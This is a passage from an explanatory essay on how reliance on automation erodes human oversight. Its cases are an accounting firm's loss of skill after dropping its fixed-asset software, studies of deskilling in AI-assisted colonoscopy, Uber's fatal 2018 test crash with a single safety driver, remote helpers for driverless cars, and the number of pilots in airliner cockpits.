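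To extend the numerical example, suppose that lack of practice makes this year's checking 10% more expensive for every ten percentage points by which last year's E fell short of 70%. The percentages are invented. A staff cut that doubles the cost of checking first lowers E from 0.70 to 0.35, as before. Over the next few years, the loop lowers E to 0.24, where it settles, and raises the system's share of decisions from 32.5% to 38%. If the organisation then hires the staff back, E recovers only to 0.48 in the first year and 0.57 in the second. In this example, the loop makes the loss larger and the recovery slower.

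The loss can also start from justified trust. If the same supervisor has the better system, with α and e at 0.9, E settles at about 0.12. Nobody has cut a post, and the supervisor is right to rely on the system. If its quality later drops back to the starting level, for example because the work has changed, a supervisor who had stayed in practice would investigate enough to be informed 70% of the time. This one would be informed 44% of the time, even if they noticed the drop at once.

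## An accounting firm that could no longer do without its software

Skill loss caused by relying on a system is hard to observe, because nobody needs the skill while the system works. An accounting firm in northern Europe exposed such a loss when it switched off its system after seven years. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) gives the firm the pseudonym AccComp. The firm has nearly 1,000 employees and annual revenue of about €130 million. One of its units does the accounts of other organisations, including energy companies with large and complicated holdings of equipment.

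### The task and the software

Fixed assets are things a business uses for years, such as buildings, machines and vehicles. Accountants spread the cost of each one over its useful life and call the yearly portion depreciation. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper on the same firm, places it in Finland, where a company may record depreciation in its accounts but put off claiming some of it on its tax return. Suppose a company writes off €20,000 of a machine's cost in its accounts and claims €15,000 on its tax return. Its accountant has to keep track of the other €5,000. After four such years the gap is €20,000, and the company may own many other assets of different ages. If the accountant mishandles the gap in one year, the mismatch can grow for years, which makes its source hard to find. The law and the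 tax office give little practical guidance, so accountants learn the work mainly by doing it.

Until 2008 AccComp's accountants did much of this by hand. The firm then bought a specialised program, which the 2023 paper calls FAMSyst. Accountants entered each asset's price and a method of depreciation. The program calculated the depreciation, allocated the differences between the accounts and the tax return, and produced a report laid out like the tax office's form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. The vendor updated it whenever the law changed. Errors in the reports had been frequent before the firm bought the program, but afterwards the tax office rarely had reason to contact the firm.

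AccComp took some precautions. It appointed one accountant as "key user", who attended outside courses and taught the others. Staff could press F1 to see the steps behind a figure, and the vendor offered training. The accountants also remained legally responsible for the reports. Misreporting can lead to a higher tax bill for the company and, in extreme cases, prison for the accountant.

In practice the staff made little use of these precautions. Sue, who had been at the firm for 15 years (all the names are pseudonyms), said of the program's reports that "you didn't have to think about anything at all". Amy often stopped listening during internal training because the program already took account of the new rules. When the tax office asked a question, Mary pasted in the program's suggested answer. Few people pressed F1. John, the team leader, said that if the program showed a way to report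 something, the team did not question it. Real authority over the reports had passed to the program, although the accountants still had formal authority.

### What the accountants could no longer do

In 2015 senior managers decided to simplify the firm's IT by putting all its accounting on one general system. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets. The managers had not realised how much the old program did. The key user disliked the decision and left soon afterwards, taking much of the firm's remaining expertise.

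The accountants had asked for certain features in the new system, but they could not list everything they needed because they did not know everything the old program did. One recalled talk of a "luxury feature" that the firm had decided to leave out. It turned out to be the function that allocated the differences between accounting and tax depreciation. Nobody did this by hand, because nobody knew it had to be done. NERL lost a software check in 2021 in much the same way.

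Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began to ask why figures in the balance sheets did not match. AccComp had to call in the old program's vendor, whose consultants traced the missing amounts and produced correct tax reports. One client asked how it could trust the firm's figures in future. When Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, asked an accountant where some numbers in a tax report had come from, the accountant said they came from the program's report.

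### What the interviews can support

The researchers found this case by chance. They went to AccComp in November 2016 to ask how automation was affecting accountants in general, and three experienced accountants told them they were struggling with work the old program used to do. By September 2020 they had interviewed 16 people: thirteen at AccComp, two at the vendor and one at the national association of accounting firms. They held 25 interviews in all, because they returned to the people most affected, including John, whom they interviewed four times. The detail is valuable because firms rarely let outsiders study this kind of failure.

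The evidence is narrow. Only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss of skill themselves, and they described it from memory. Nobody had tested their skills before, during or after the program's use. The firm used the program for over a decade according to the first paper, but for seven years according to the second. Amy had not done this work by hand before the program arrived, so in her case the program prevented a skill from developing.

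The study also had no comparison firm, so it is hard to say how much of the trouble came from years of reliance on the software and how much from a badly planned change of system and the loss of one expert. In 2018, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggested comparing similar firms that had kept the same software with others that had dropped it. They later showed their explanation to four practitioners at two other accounting companies, who found it convincing. That makes the explanation more plausible, but the practitioners had no data to test it.

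### Shifting the burden

The explanation builds on a pattern called "shifting the burden", which the management writer Peter Senge described in *The Fifth Discipline*. A tired person can drink coffee or sleep better. Coffee works at once, but it distracts from the lack of sleep, so the person comes to need more coffee. In Senge's terms, coffee is a symptomatic solution and better sleep is a fundamental one. Symptomatic solutions can be useful as long as they do not displace the fundamental ones.

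At AccComp, fixed-asset work was slow and tedious. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues identify two ways to ease this burden. An accountant can do the work attentively and become faster over years of experience, or give it to a program and get relief immediately.

From there, their model runs as follows. The program proves reliable and copes with difficult cases, so the accountants hand more of the work to it. Nothing goes wrong, and they become complacent, meaning that they assume all is well without checking. They then let three habits slip:

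- **Awareness of the activity.** They stop following the steps that lead to a figure.
- **Upkeep of competence.** They stop keeping up with the tax rules.
- **Assessment of output.** They send reports to the tax office without examining them.

As these habits weaken, the accountants forget what they knew and do not keep up with what is new. Doing the work by hand becomes harder than it was at the start, which gives them another reason to leave it to the program. This resembles the loop in the economic models, but the accountants are also unaware of what they are losing, because the program prevents the mistakes that would normally reveal it.

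The model has a second loop for managers. The program saved time, which improved the unit's results and reassured the managers, so they saw no reason to insist on training. They required only the key user to attend outside courses and did not assess anyone's knowledge. John said nobody had recognised the risk while the program was in use. External rules can interrupt this loop, for example where a profession requires its members to keep certain skills, but no such rule was strong enough at AccComp.

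The F1 function and the vendor's support, a safeguard meant to help staff understand the program, may have made matters worse. The researchers concluded that they also made staff more comfortable relying on the program, because an explanation was always available. A manager who counts such a function as a backup therefore needs to find out how often people use it.

The researchers chose Senge's pattern after they began analysing the interviews, and they did not measure the strength of any link in their model. The model gives a credible account of how the firm lost the skill, but it cannot predict how quickly another firm would lose a skill. The study's most practical suggestion is to monitor the three habits, since it is easier to see whether anyone checks the reports than to measure what people still know.

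### The recovery and its cost

The accountants could still open the records of long-standing clients in the old program, and they exported spreadsheets from it to work out how it had reached its figures. They studied its manual and the tax rules, asked colleagues in other departments, and wrote instructions. The firm held workshops on example cases and sent staff to Chamber of Commerce courses, this time making attendance compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving. Carol also changed the team leader's role so that staff would solve problems among themselves and turn to the leader only as a last resort.

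Neither paper gives a total cost for the episode. The firm paid for consultants and courses, and one accountant who had mostly done general bookkeeping now spent most of her time on fixed assets. The accounting manager complained that the manual work consumed almost all the thin profit margin in outsourced accounting. Even so, he called the change "a good return to the roots", because staff would now notice if a number looked wrong. He still thought automation was the right direction for the business, and AccComp later tried to automate some of the repetitive steps in the new system.

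The firm was fortunate that the vendor was still in business and willing to help, that the old records were readable, and that the accountants could correct a wrong tax report months later. Without these advantages, the same loss of skill would have done much more harm.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the underlying problem in 1983, in an article on industrial control called "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the routine parts of a job and leave people to monitor the system and step in when it cannot handle a situation. Stepping in is the hardest part of the job, and people now have to do it without the routine work that used to keep them in practice. Bainbridge also saw that the effect could be delayed, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have learned to run it by hand, while their successors never acquire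 that skill. Sue and Amy correspond to these two generations.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators so seldom get to practise. AccComp did the opposite and provided less training because the program was reliable. Airlines face the same difficulty, since pilots seldom get to practise manual flying.

Bainbridge wrote mainly about systems that fail or meet conditions they cannot handle. At AccComp the program never failed, and the trouble began when managers withdrew it. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that organisations that remove an AI system often expect human skills to return by themselves, and cites the 2018 paper on AccComp as evidence against this assumption. But well-documented cases are rare. Frimpong also discusses a recruiting tool that Amazon abandoned after it learned to mark down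 some women's applications, but acknowledges that no independent account shows how the tool affected recruiters' later judgement.

### Measuring the loss in endoscopists

Doctors can measure the kind of skill loss that AccComp's accountants could only describe. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, which are precancerous growths in the bowel. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

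The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% mentioned earlier comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). In late 2021, four Polish centres installed an AI system that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. From then on, the examination date determined whether the AI was on, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 unaided ones from the three months after. The 19 doctors had an average of nearly 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The estimated fall of six percentage points had a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 and remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

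The doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with the AI on. This was about three points higher than in unaided examinations from the same period, but no improvement on the doctors' rate before the AI arrived, although the difference from that earlier rate could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI for this reason. If people get worse at working alone, a system they use will look better by comparison, and their organisation will have more reason to rely on it.

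Doctors in the Polish study were not randomly assigned to work with or without the AI for the whole period, so anything else that changed between autumn and winter could have affected the rate. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) lists trends over time, a different mix of patients and seasonal variation as possible explanations. One large change was that Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so they could not tell whether the doctors had begun to hurry, in which case the cause would be having less spare time.

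The fall was also uneven. Among the 14 male doctors, the rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Among the five female doctors, it fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, which by a simple calculation accounts for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started highest, but unusually high rates tend to drop back towards the average anyway, as Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) per examination did not change.

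Three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over decades. The researchers argued that such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in that time, to rule out other influences on their skill, but the same argument applies to the influence of AI. A drop in attention seems more likely than a loss of skill. Doctors who have help on some days may search less carefully on days without it, and the researchers suggested something similar.

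A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 supports this reading. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their figures are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

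| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (on days without AI) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI withdrawn) |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI withdrawn) |

The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better while they had the AI. Adjusted for differences between patients, neither group's results were clearly better or worse after the AI was removed than before it was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, appearing while doctors alternate between working with and without AI and disappearing some time after they stop using it.

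The Norwegian trial does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, its results are compatible with both a fall of roughly five points and a small rise. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. This group was also still learning during the study, which ran from 2021 to 2025, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some loss. The same problem affects *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2026), a study by Okumura and colleagues at one Japanese centre from 2021 to 2023. According to Pedersen and colleagues, it found that detection without AI did not fall over the three years.

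The colonoscopy research is therefore weak evidence for the kind of skill erosion that AccComp's accountants described, though it gives some support to the idea that people look less carefully once they are used to having help. The difference matters when planning a backup, because attention might recover in weeks, while AccComp needed about two years to rebuild its knowledge.

### Whether the skill was worth keeping

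*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses said they feared losing skills by relying too much on AI. But some skills are no longer worth the effort of keeping. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes the surgeon Nabil Chehade, who used to worry that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open an abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

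AccComp's accountants can be defended in a similar way. The program made fewer mistakes than they had, and neither paper reports that it produced a wrong tax report in seven years. Their trust was justified, and if the firm had kept the program, the lost skill might never have caused any harm. But Chehade's surgeons could let an old skill go because new techniques had replaced it, whereas AccComp's managers removed the replacement, assuming that the accountants still had the old skill. Even if they had kept the program, the firm would have depended on a vendor that could have raised its prices or made an error nobody at AccComp could catch.

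AccComp lost its human backup because its accountants' skills faded. The program did the work well, so nobody had to practise, and the firm then lost the program's best-informed user as well. As far as the papers show, the firm did not cut accountants' posts to save money. The accountants began to defer to the program because it was accurate, so the loss of backup does not explain how the program first gained authority. Their loss of skill then made it difficult for them to stop deferring to it.

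Nobody at AccComp decided that the program should determine what went into the tax reports. Managers chose to buy it, but they expected the accountants to go on understanding the work. Carol said it was against her principles for an accountant to cite the program's report as the source of a number. The handover was not deliberate delegation, because the people entitled to make that choice believed they had not made it.

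While the program was running, any accountant could have refused to send a report, but most could not have worked out the correct figures in a difficult case. Carol and the key user knew enough to challenge the program, and the vendor's staff could have corrected it, but none of them routinely checked the reports before they went out. Senior managers had the power to switch the program off, but when they did, neither they nor the accountants who had to take over the work knew that the program had been allocating the depreciation differences.

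## Uber's test car: one safety driver instead of two

On the night of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue. Rafaela Vasquez, who was supervising the system alone in the car, was looking away from the road. Unlike AccComp's accountants, she still had the skill to overrule the software. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two employees in each test car.

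The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators could work out what the car and driver were doing in the seconds before the impact from the car's sensor records and a video of the driver.

### From two people to one

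Under Uber's original procedure, the person in the driver's seat watched the road and stood ready to take over. A second employee, the "event tagger", sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017 Uber merged the two jobs. It had installed a tablet that let the driver log an event with one or two touches. Uber told the NTSB that this made the work simple enough for one person, and that the change let it run more test cars. Vasquez had started training as a tagger and switched to working alone on 25 October. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

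The tablet took over the tagger's note-taking. But a second person could also spot hazards, and their presence reminded the driver to pay attention, as the NTSB pointed out. Neither function was among the tagger's listed tasks, so Uber could remove both without cutting a listed safety duty. The remaining driver also had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet.

A camera in each car faced the driver, and supervisors could have used the recordings to check whether drivers were paying attention, but Uber said that spot checks were infrequent and usually followed a report of misconduct. It encouraged operators to report each other, but a driver working alone had no colleague in the car who could do so. Even with so little checking, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers therefore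 had evidence before the crash that some drivers were not watching the road. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed recordings of Vasquez.

### The last six seconds

The car was travelling at about 45 mph and slowed a little towards the end because it was approaching a planned right turn.

| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
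| 5.6 | Radar detects her; system classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Changes classification to "other" (unknown) and predicts she will stay still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts she will stay still or travel along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes to "bicycle", soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Looking down |
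| 1.5 | Changes to "other", partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Changes to "bicycle", in the car's path; registers an emergency and holds off braking | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the driver steers | Steers left |
| 0 | – | Car hits Herzberg at 39 mph |

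The driver first braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The system predicted an object's movement from its type and its earlier positions. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded those positions. It treated unknown objects as stationary. It could predict that someone would cross outside a crosswalk only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing this way, and their training included motorised dummies that did so.

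Uber's engineers built in the braking delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If avoiding a collision required braking harder or more abruptly than set limits, the software held off braking for one second while it rechecked the hazard or the driver took over. It did not warn the driver when this second began. If braking within the limits could still prevent the crash after that, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, although hard braking would have made the impact less severe.

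The Volvo also had its own collision warning and emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its own system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. It avoided the collision in 17 variations and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the car was near 43 mph, the top speed at which the system could respond to pedestrians. Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, independently recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal.

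### What Uber expected of the driver

According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react. She would have come into normal view as the car left a bend, 3.9 seconds before impact. To stop in time, the driver had to brake fully within the next 1.9 seconds. At the end of that window, about two seconds before impact, the software still classified Herzberg as a bicycle that would stay in the next lane. It registered an emergency 0.8 seconds later, so a driver who waited for the system to react would have been too late. Uber also expected drivers to step in only when a collision was imminent, not merely because the system had misclassified something.

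Ordinary drivers spot such hazards all the time, but they are also steering. Vasquez had to sit with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake while the car drove itself around an 11-mile loop. Uber allowed her to do this for four and a half hours before a compulsory break. She had completed the loop in automated mode 73 times.

People in this position tend to develop automation complacency, where they monitor a system too little, typically because it seldom fails. Complacency is related to automation bias, but a complacent person may not look at the system's output at all. The NTSB cites evidence of complacency from air traffic control, aviation accidents and simulated industrial plants.

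While the car was moving on public roads that night, Vasquez spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put her phone. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, one lap earlier on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. Streaming records show a television programme was playing on her account for the whole trip. She told investigators she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not.

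Complacency explains only part of this. Vasquez positioned the phone about 15 minutes before setting off, and she knew the rule against using it. The NTSB called her longest look "deliberate engagement in visual distraction" but regarded prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency. Deliberate rule-breaking and complacency are compatible, because people break rules more readily when doing so has had no bad consequences. In a separate statement, Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, asked why anyone would behave like this and pointed to the 73 successful trips.

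Those trips were weak evidence that the car was safe. Even if a driver had needed to intervene on one trip in 25, on average, there would still have been about a 5% chance of 73 trips in a row without an intervention. AccComp's accountants had relied on a finished product with a good record, but Uber was testing its system because it expected to find faults.

### The findings and Uber's changes

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture for three contributing failures, which were poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers, and a lack of measures against their complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

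Uber's self-driving group employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division and no formal safety plan. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, also acted as safety manager. The official statement of cause does not mention the second operator, but investigators separately found that removing this person gave the remaining driver more to do, reduced redundancy and worsened the effects of weak oversight.

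Uber stopped road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It went back to two people per car, and this time the passenger's duties explicitly included watching the road. If the driver looked away for several seconds, a new camera sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also cut time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift.

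Uber removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's emergency braking on. To stop the two systems from conflicting, it moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority over the brakes. Uber had switched off Volvo's braking because of this conflict, which took at most nine months to solve. In Uber's own simulation, its later software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and prevented the crash. Better software alone might have saved Herzberg, but companies test on the road because they do not yet know what their software will get wrong.

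In July 2018, Pennsylvania's transport department issued guidance strongly influenced by the Tempe crash. For tests above 25 mph, the department asked companies to use either two operators or one with extra training. Applying for a permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing in the state had obtained one by late 2019, and all used two people. The guidance is a weaker protection than the rule requiring two pilots in an airliner, because a company could meet it by giving a single operator extra training.

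### The driver's conviction

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023 and that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber faced no criminal charge; the Yavapai County Attorney's Office reviewed the case and concluded in March 2019 that there was no basis for one. Arizona suspended Uber's testing. The NTSB, which has no power to assign legal blame, recommended that Uber finish setting up a safety management system.

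The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had limited control over what it did. This protects the reputation of the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". John Naughton's Observer column *Moral crumple zones* applied the idea to Uber's driver and to the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant.

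The description fits Vasquez only partly. She could have braked, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, so it was reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But she had no say in the decisions to remove the second driver, disable the Volvo's automatic braking and add a silent one-second delay, each of which made a lapse of attention more dangerous. According to Streetsblog USA, Uber acknowledged that it had underestimated how difficult the drivers' job would be. Vasquez was the only person to receive a criminal penalty, although investigators had found causes throughout the company and in the state government.

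Elish's argument also suggests why an organisation might keep a person formally in charge after removing the support they need. That person can still take the blame, even if they can no longer prevent the failure. Nothing in the crash investigation suggests that Uber kept its drivers for this purpose, but the arrangement had that effect.

### A decision about cost that affected authority

Uber removed the second employee to run more cars, disabled Volvo's automatic braking because of a technical conflict, and restricted its own system's braking to avoid false alarms. Each change had a sensible reason, but relied on the driver to make up for the lost backup. Uber had no dedicated safety manager, so nobody had the specific job of considering all three changes together.

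Uber reserved hard braking for the driver and never decided to give the system final authority in an emergency. In practice, the system had authority over the car whenever Vasquez looked away. When the emergency came, the software waited for a driver who was not ready to act, so for about a second neither was in effective control.

The available evidence suggests that Uber removed the second operator for reasons of cost and capacity. It gave only operational reasons, and the driver's formal authority stayed the same. But the change affected real authority, because it removed the person best placed to notice that the driver had stopped supervising. An organisation can avoid this mistake if, before cutting a post, it asks what the person does beyond the listed tasks.

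It is less clear whether a second person would have saved Herzberg. A last-moment warning seems unlikely to have worked, because the tagger might have been looking at the laptop and would have had to shout more than two seconds before impact. It is more plausible that a second person would have deterred the driver from watching television, since few people would stream a programme for 40 minutes next to a colleague who could report them. However, Uber caught 18 operators using phones over a period that included months when its cars carried two people, and the NTSB does not break that number down by crew size. Two people can also each rely on the other to watch, as Sagan's guards did.

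Vasquez was the only person who could have stopped the car that night. Supervisors could have discovered her habit earlier by watching the recordings, and Uber's managers could have restored any of the three backups. Arizona officials could have set conditions for testing, but the state did not even require an application.

### Remote staff for driverless cars in 2026

Several companies now run cars with nobody in the driver's seat, supported by staff in remote centres. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these staff do. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Each agent supports fewer active cars than that, because some of the fleet will be off the road at any given time. The cars cover more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour that an agent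 is on duty. In its letter to the senator, Waymo withheld its official ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential. Chinese regulators long required about one remote operator for every three cars but have since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress.

These ratios do not measure how closely anyone supervises the cars, because Waymo's agents do not watch them continuously. When a car meets a confusing situation, such as an unusual obstruction, it sends a request. An agent answers within seconds and returns to a general pool, and the car can reject the advice. The car must avoid collisions in real time on its own. The agents therefore offer no protection against the kind of error that killed Herzberg, because a car will not send a request about a hazard it does not recognise.

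Most of the other companies described similar limits. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told the senator that remote staff can advise Aurora's driverless trucks but cannot drive them. May Mobility, Motional, Nuro and Zoox also ruled out remote driving. Tesla said its staff can take direct control as a last resort, at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but as of February had used it only in training.

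*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff step in. Motional disclosed that help with unusual stationary obstacles had fallen from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6%, but it has not disclosed the total number of interactions. Even a full count would be hard to interpret, since requests for help may become less frequent because the car has improved or because it fails to detect when it needs help. The US has no federal standards for this work, and Markey urged safety officials to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

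Unlike Uber in 2018, these companies openly say that the system does the driving, so they have delegated it deliberately. Waymo's own comparison found that, over 127 million miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. If that figure is right, putting a safety driver back in every car would probably prevent few serious crashes. The remote staff are still a limited fallback. If a large power cut left a tenth of Waymo's fleet needing help at once, 70 agents would have to handle 300 cars. Waymo says its cars can pull over safely if no agent responds.

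The companies also assured the senator that their systems would reject unsafe advice. Markey's office cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. In this case, the car failed to catch the agent's mistake. One incident cannot show how often this happens, but it does reveal a weakness. A car that requests help because its software is uncertain may have little information of its own for detecting a wrong answer.

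## The airliner cockpit: a second pilot kept by rule

On a modern airliner, the autopilot flies most of the cruise and a computer works out the route, but there are still two pilots in the cockpit. Uber dropped its second operator by changing its own procedures. A European airline cannot do the same, because the law requires two pilots on every commercial jet flight and on any commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Manufacturers have openly asked for an exception during the cruise, and researchers examined the idea before any airline could try it.

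### What the second pilot does

At any moment, one pilot flies the aircraft or directs the autopilot while the other monitors. They divide the flying, navigation and radio calls, and check each other's settings and decisions. If one falls ill, the other takes over.

Noticing that a colleague is ill is hard to automate. A pilot can spot sweating, a change in skin colour or an illogical input, and ask a question. In a 1971 study that simulated subtle incapacitation, the other pilot took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, and 90 seconds on average. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, cite this figure as the standard a machine would have to match. Medical examinations cannot predict more than half of incapacitations.

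### From three crew to two

Many airliners once carried a third cockpit crew member, usually a flight engineer, who looked after systems such as engines and fuel. Jets designed for two pilots entered US service in the mid-1960s, but the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union, resisted smaller crews. ALPA's *Aviation's Safeguard* acknowledges that the first Boeing 737s had three-person cockpit crews partly because of the union's policy.

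In August 1980 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved a new jet, the DC-9-80, to fly with two pilots. The pilots' union, ALPA, objected. The following March an agreement with the union averted a walkout and led to a presidential task force, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981). The task force's three members had 120 days to do their work. They held ten days of public hearings, observed flights from the cockpit and published their findings as *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement* (McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf, 1981).

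Supporters of three-person crews argued that workload could suddenly overwhelm two pilots and that a third pair of eyes helped avoid collisions. Supporters of two-person crews replied that automation had taken over much of the third person's work, and that a bored crew member could distract the others. To test these claims, McLucas and colleagues compiled 230 accidents involving US scheduled passenger jets between 1971 and 1980. Investigators had named a pilot's or flight engineer's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of them.

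| US passenger jets, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related accidents per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents per million flight hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related accidents per million flight hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant. Most of that difference came from turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s, which flew with three crew. McLucas and colleagues called the two safety records "statistically indistinguishable" and concluded that two-person crews were at least as safe.

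The accident figures were too small to support that conclusion. The published rates imply that only about 23 of the 74 crew-related accidents involved two-person crews. By a rough calculation, the true accident rate per departure for two-person crews could have been anywhere from half that of three-person crews to nearly 40% above it. In voluntary reports, two-person crews seemed to stray from their assigned altitude more often, while three-person crews reported more near misses per departure. When a three-person crew saw conflicting traffic in time to avoid it, the third person had seen it first in 37% of cases, so the extra lookout was of some use.

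The task force had firmer support in the aircraft's design and testing. The manufacturer had analysed the crew's tasks minute by minute and flown trials to show that two people could manage them. For the remaining risks, the task force recommended collision-warning systems and fewer distractions in the cockpit. The third crew member's main job had largely disappeared before the post was removed, whereas no machine yet does most of a second pilot's checking.

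### The request to fly with one

Between 2019 and 2022, Airbus and Dassault proposed extended minimum-crew operations to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Travel Tomorrow reported. Both pilots would be present for take-off and landing, but one could leave to sleep during the cruise. Single-pilot operations, with one pilot for the whole flight, might follow. EASA commissioned Dutch and German aerospace centres to find out whether extended minimum-crew operations could be as safe as keeping two pilots in the cockpit throughout.

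The researchers first described how two pilots handle a range of situations, from routine radio calls to a fire, then worked out what would change if one were asleep. They reviewed earlier research, interviewed manufacturers, surveyed European pilots and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators in which one pilot was off duty for up to 150 minutes. European guidance already lets a pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes, so the proposal would leave the other pilot without backup for longer and move the resting pilot further away.

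Rutten and colleagues found problems with replacing each of the second pilot's functions. In one experiment, pilots in 80% of the crews reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep. No single instrument could detect every kind of incapacitation. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes but might miss subtle signs, and many cargo flights carry no attendants. Software could check for illogical inputs, but pilots may not need to make any inputs for long stretches of the cruise.

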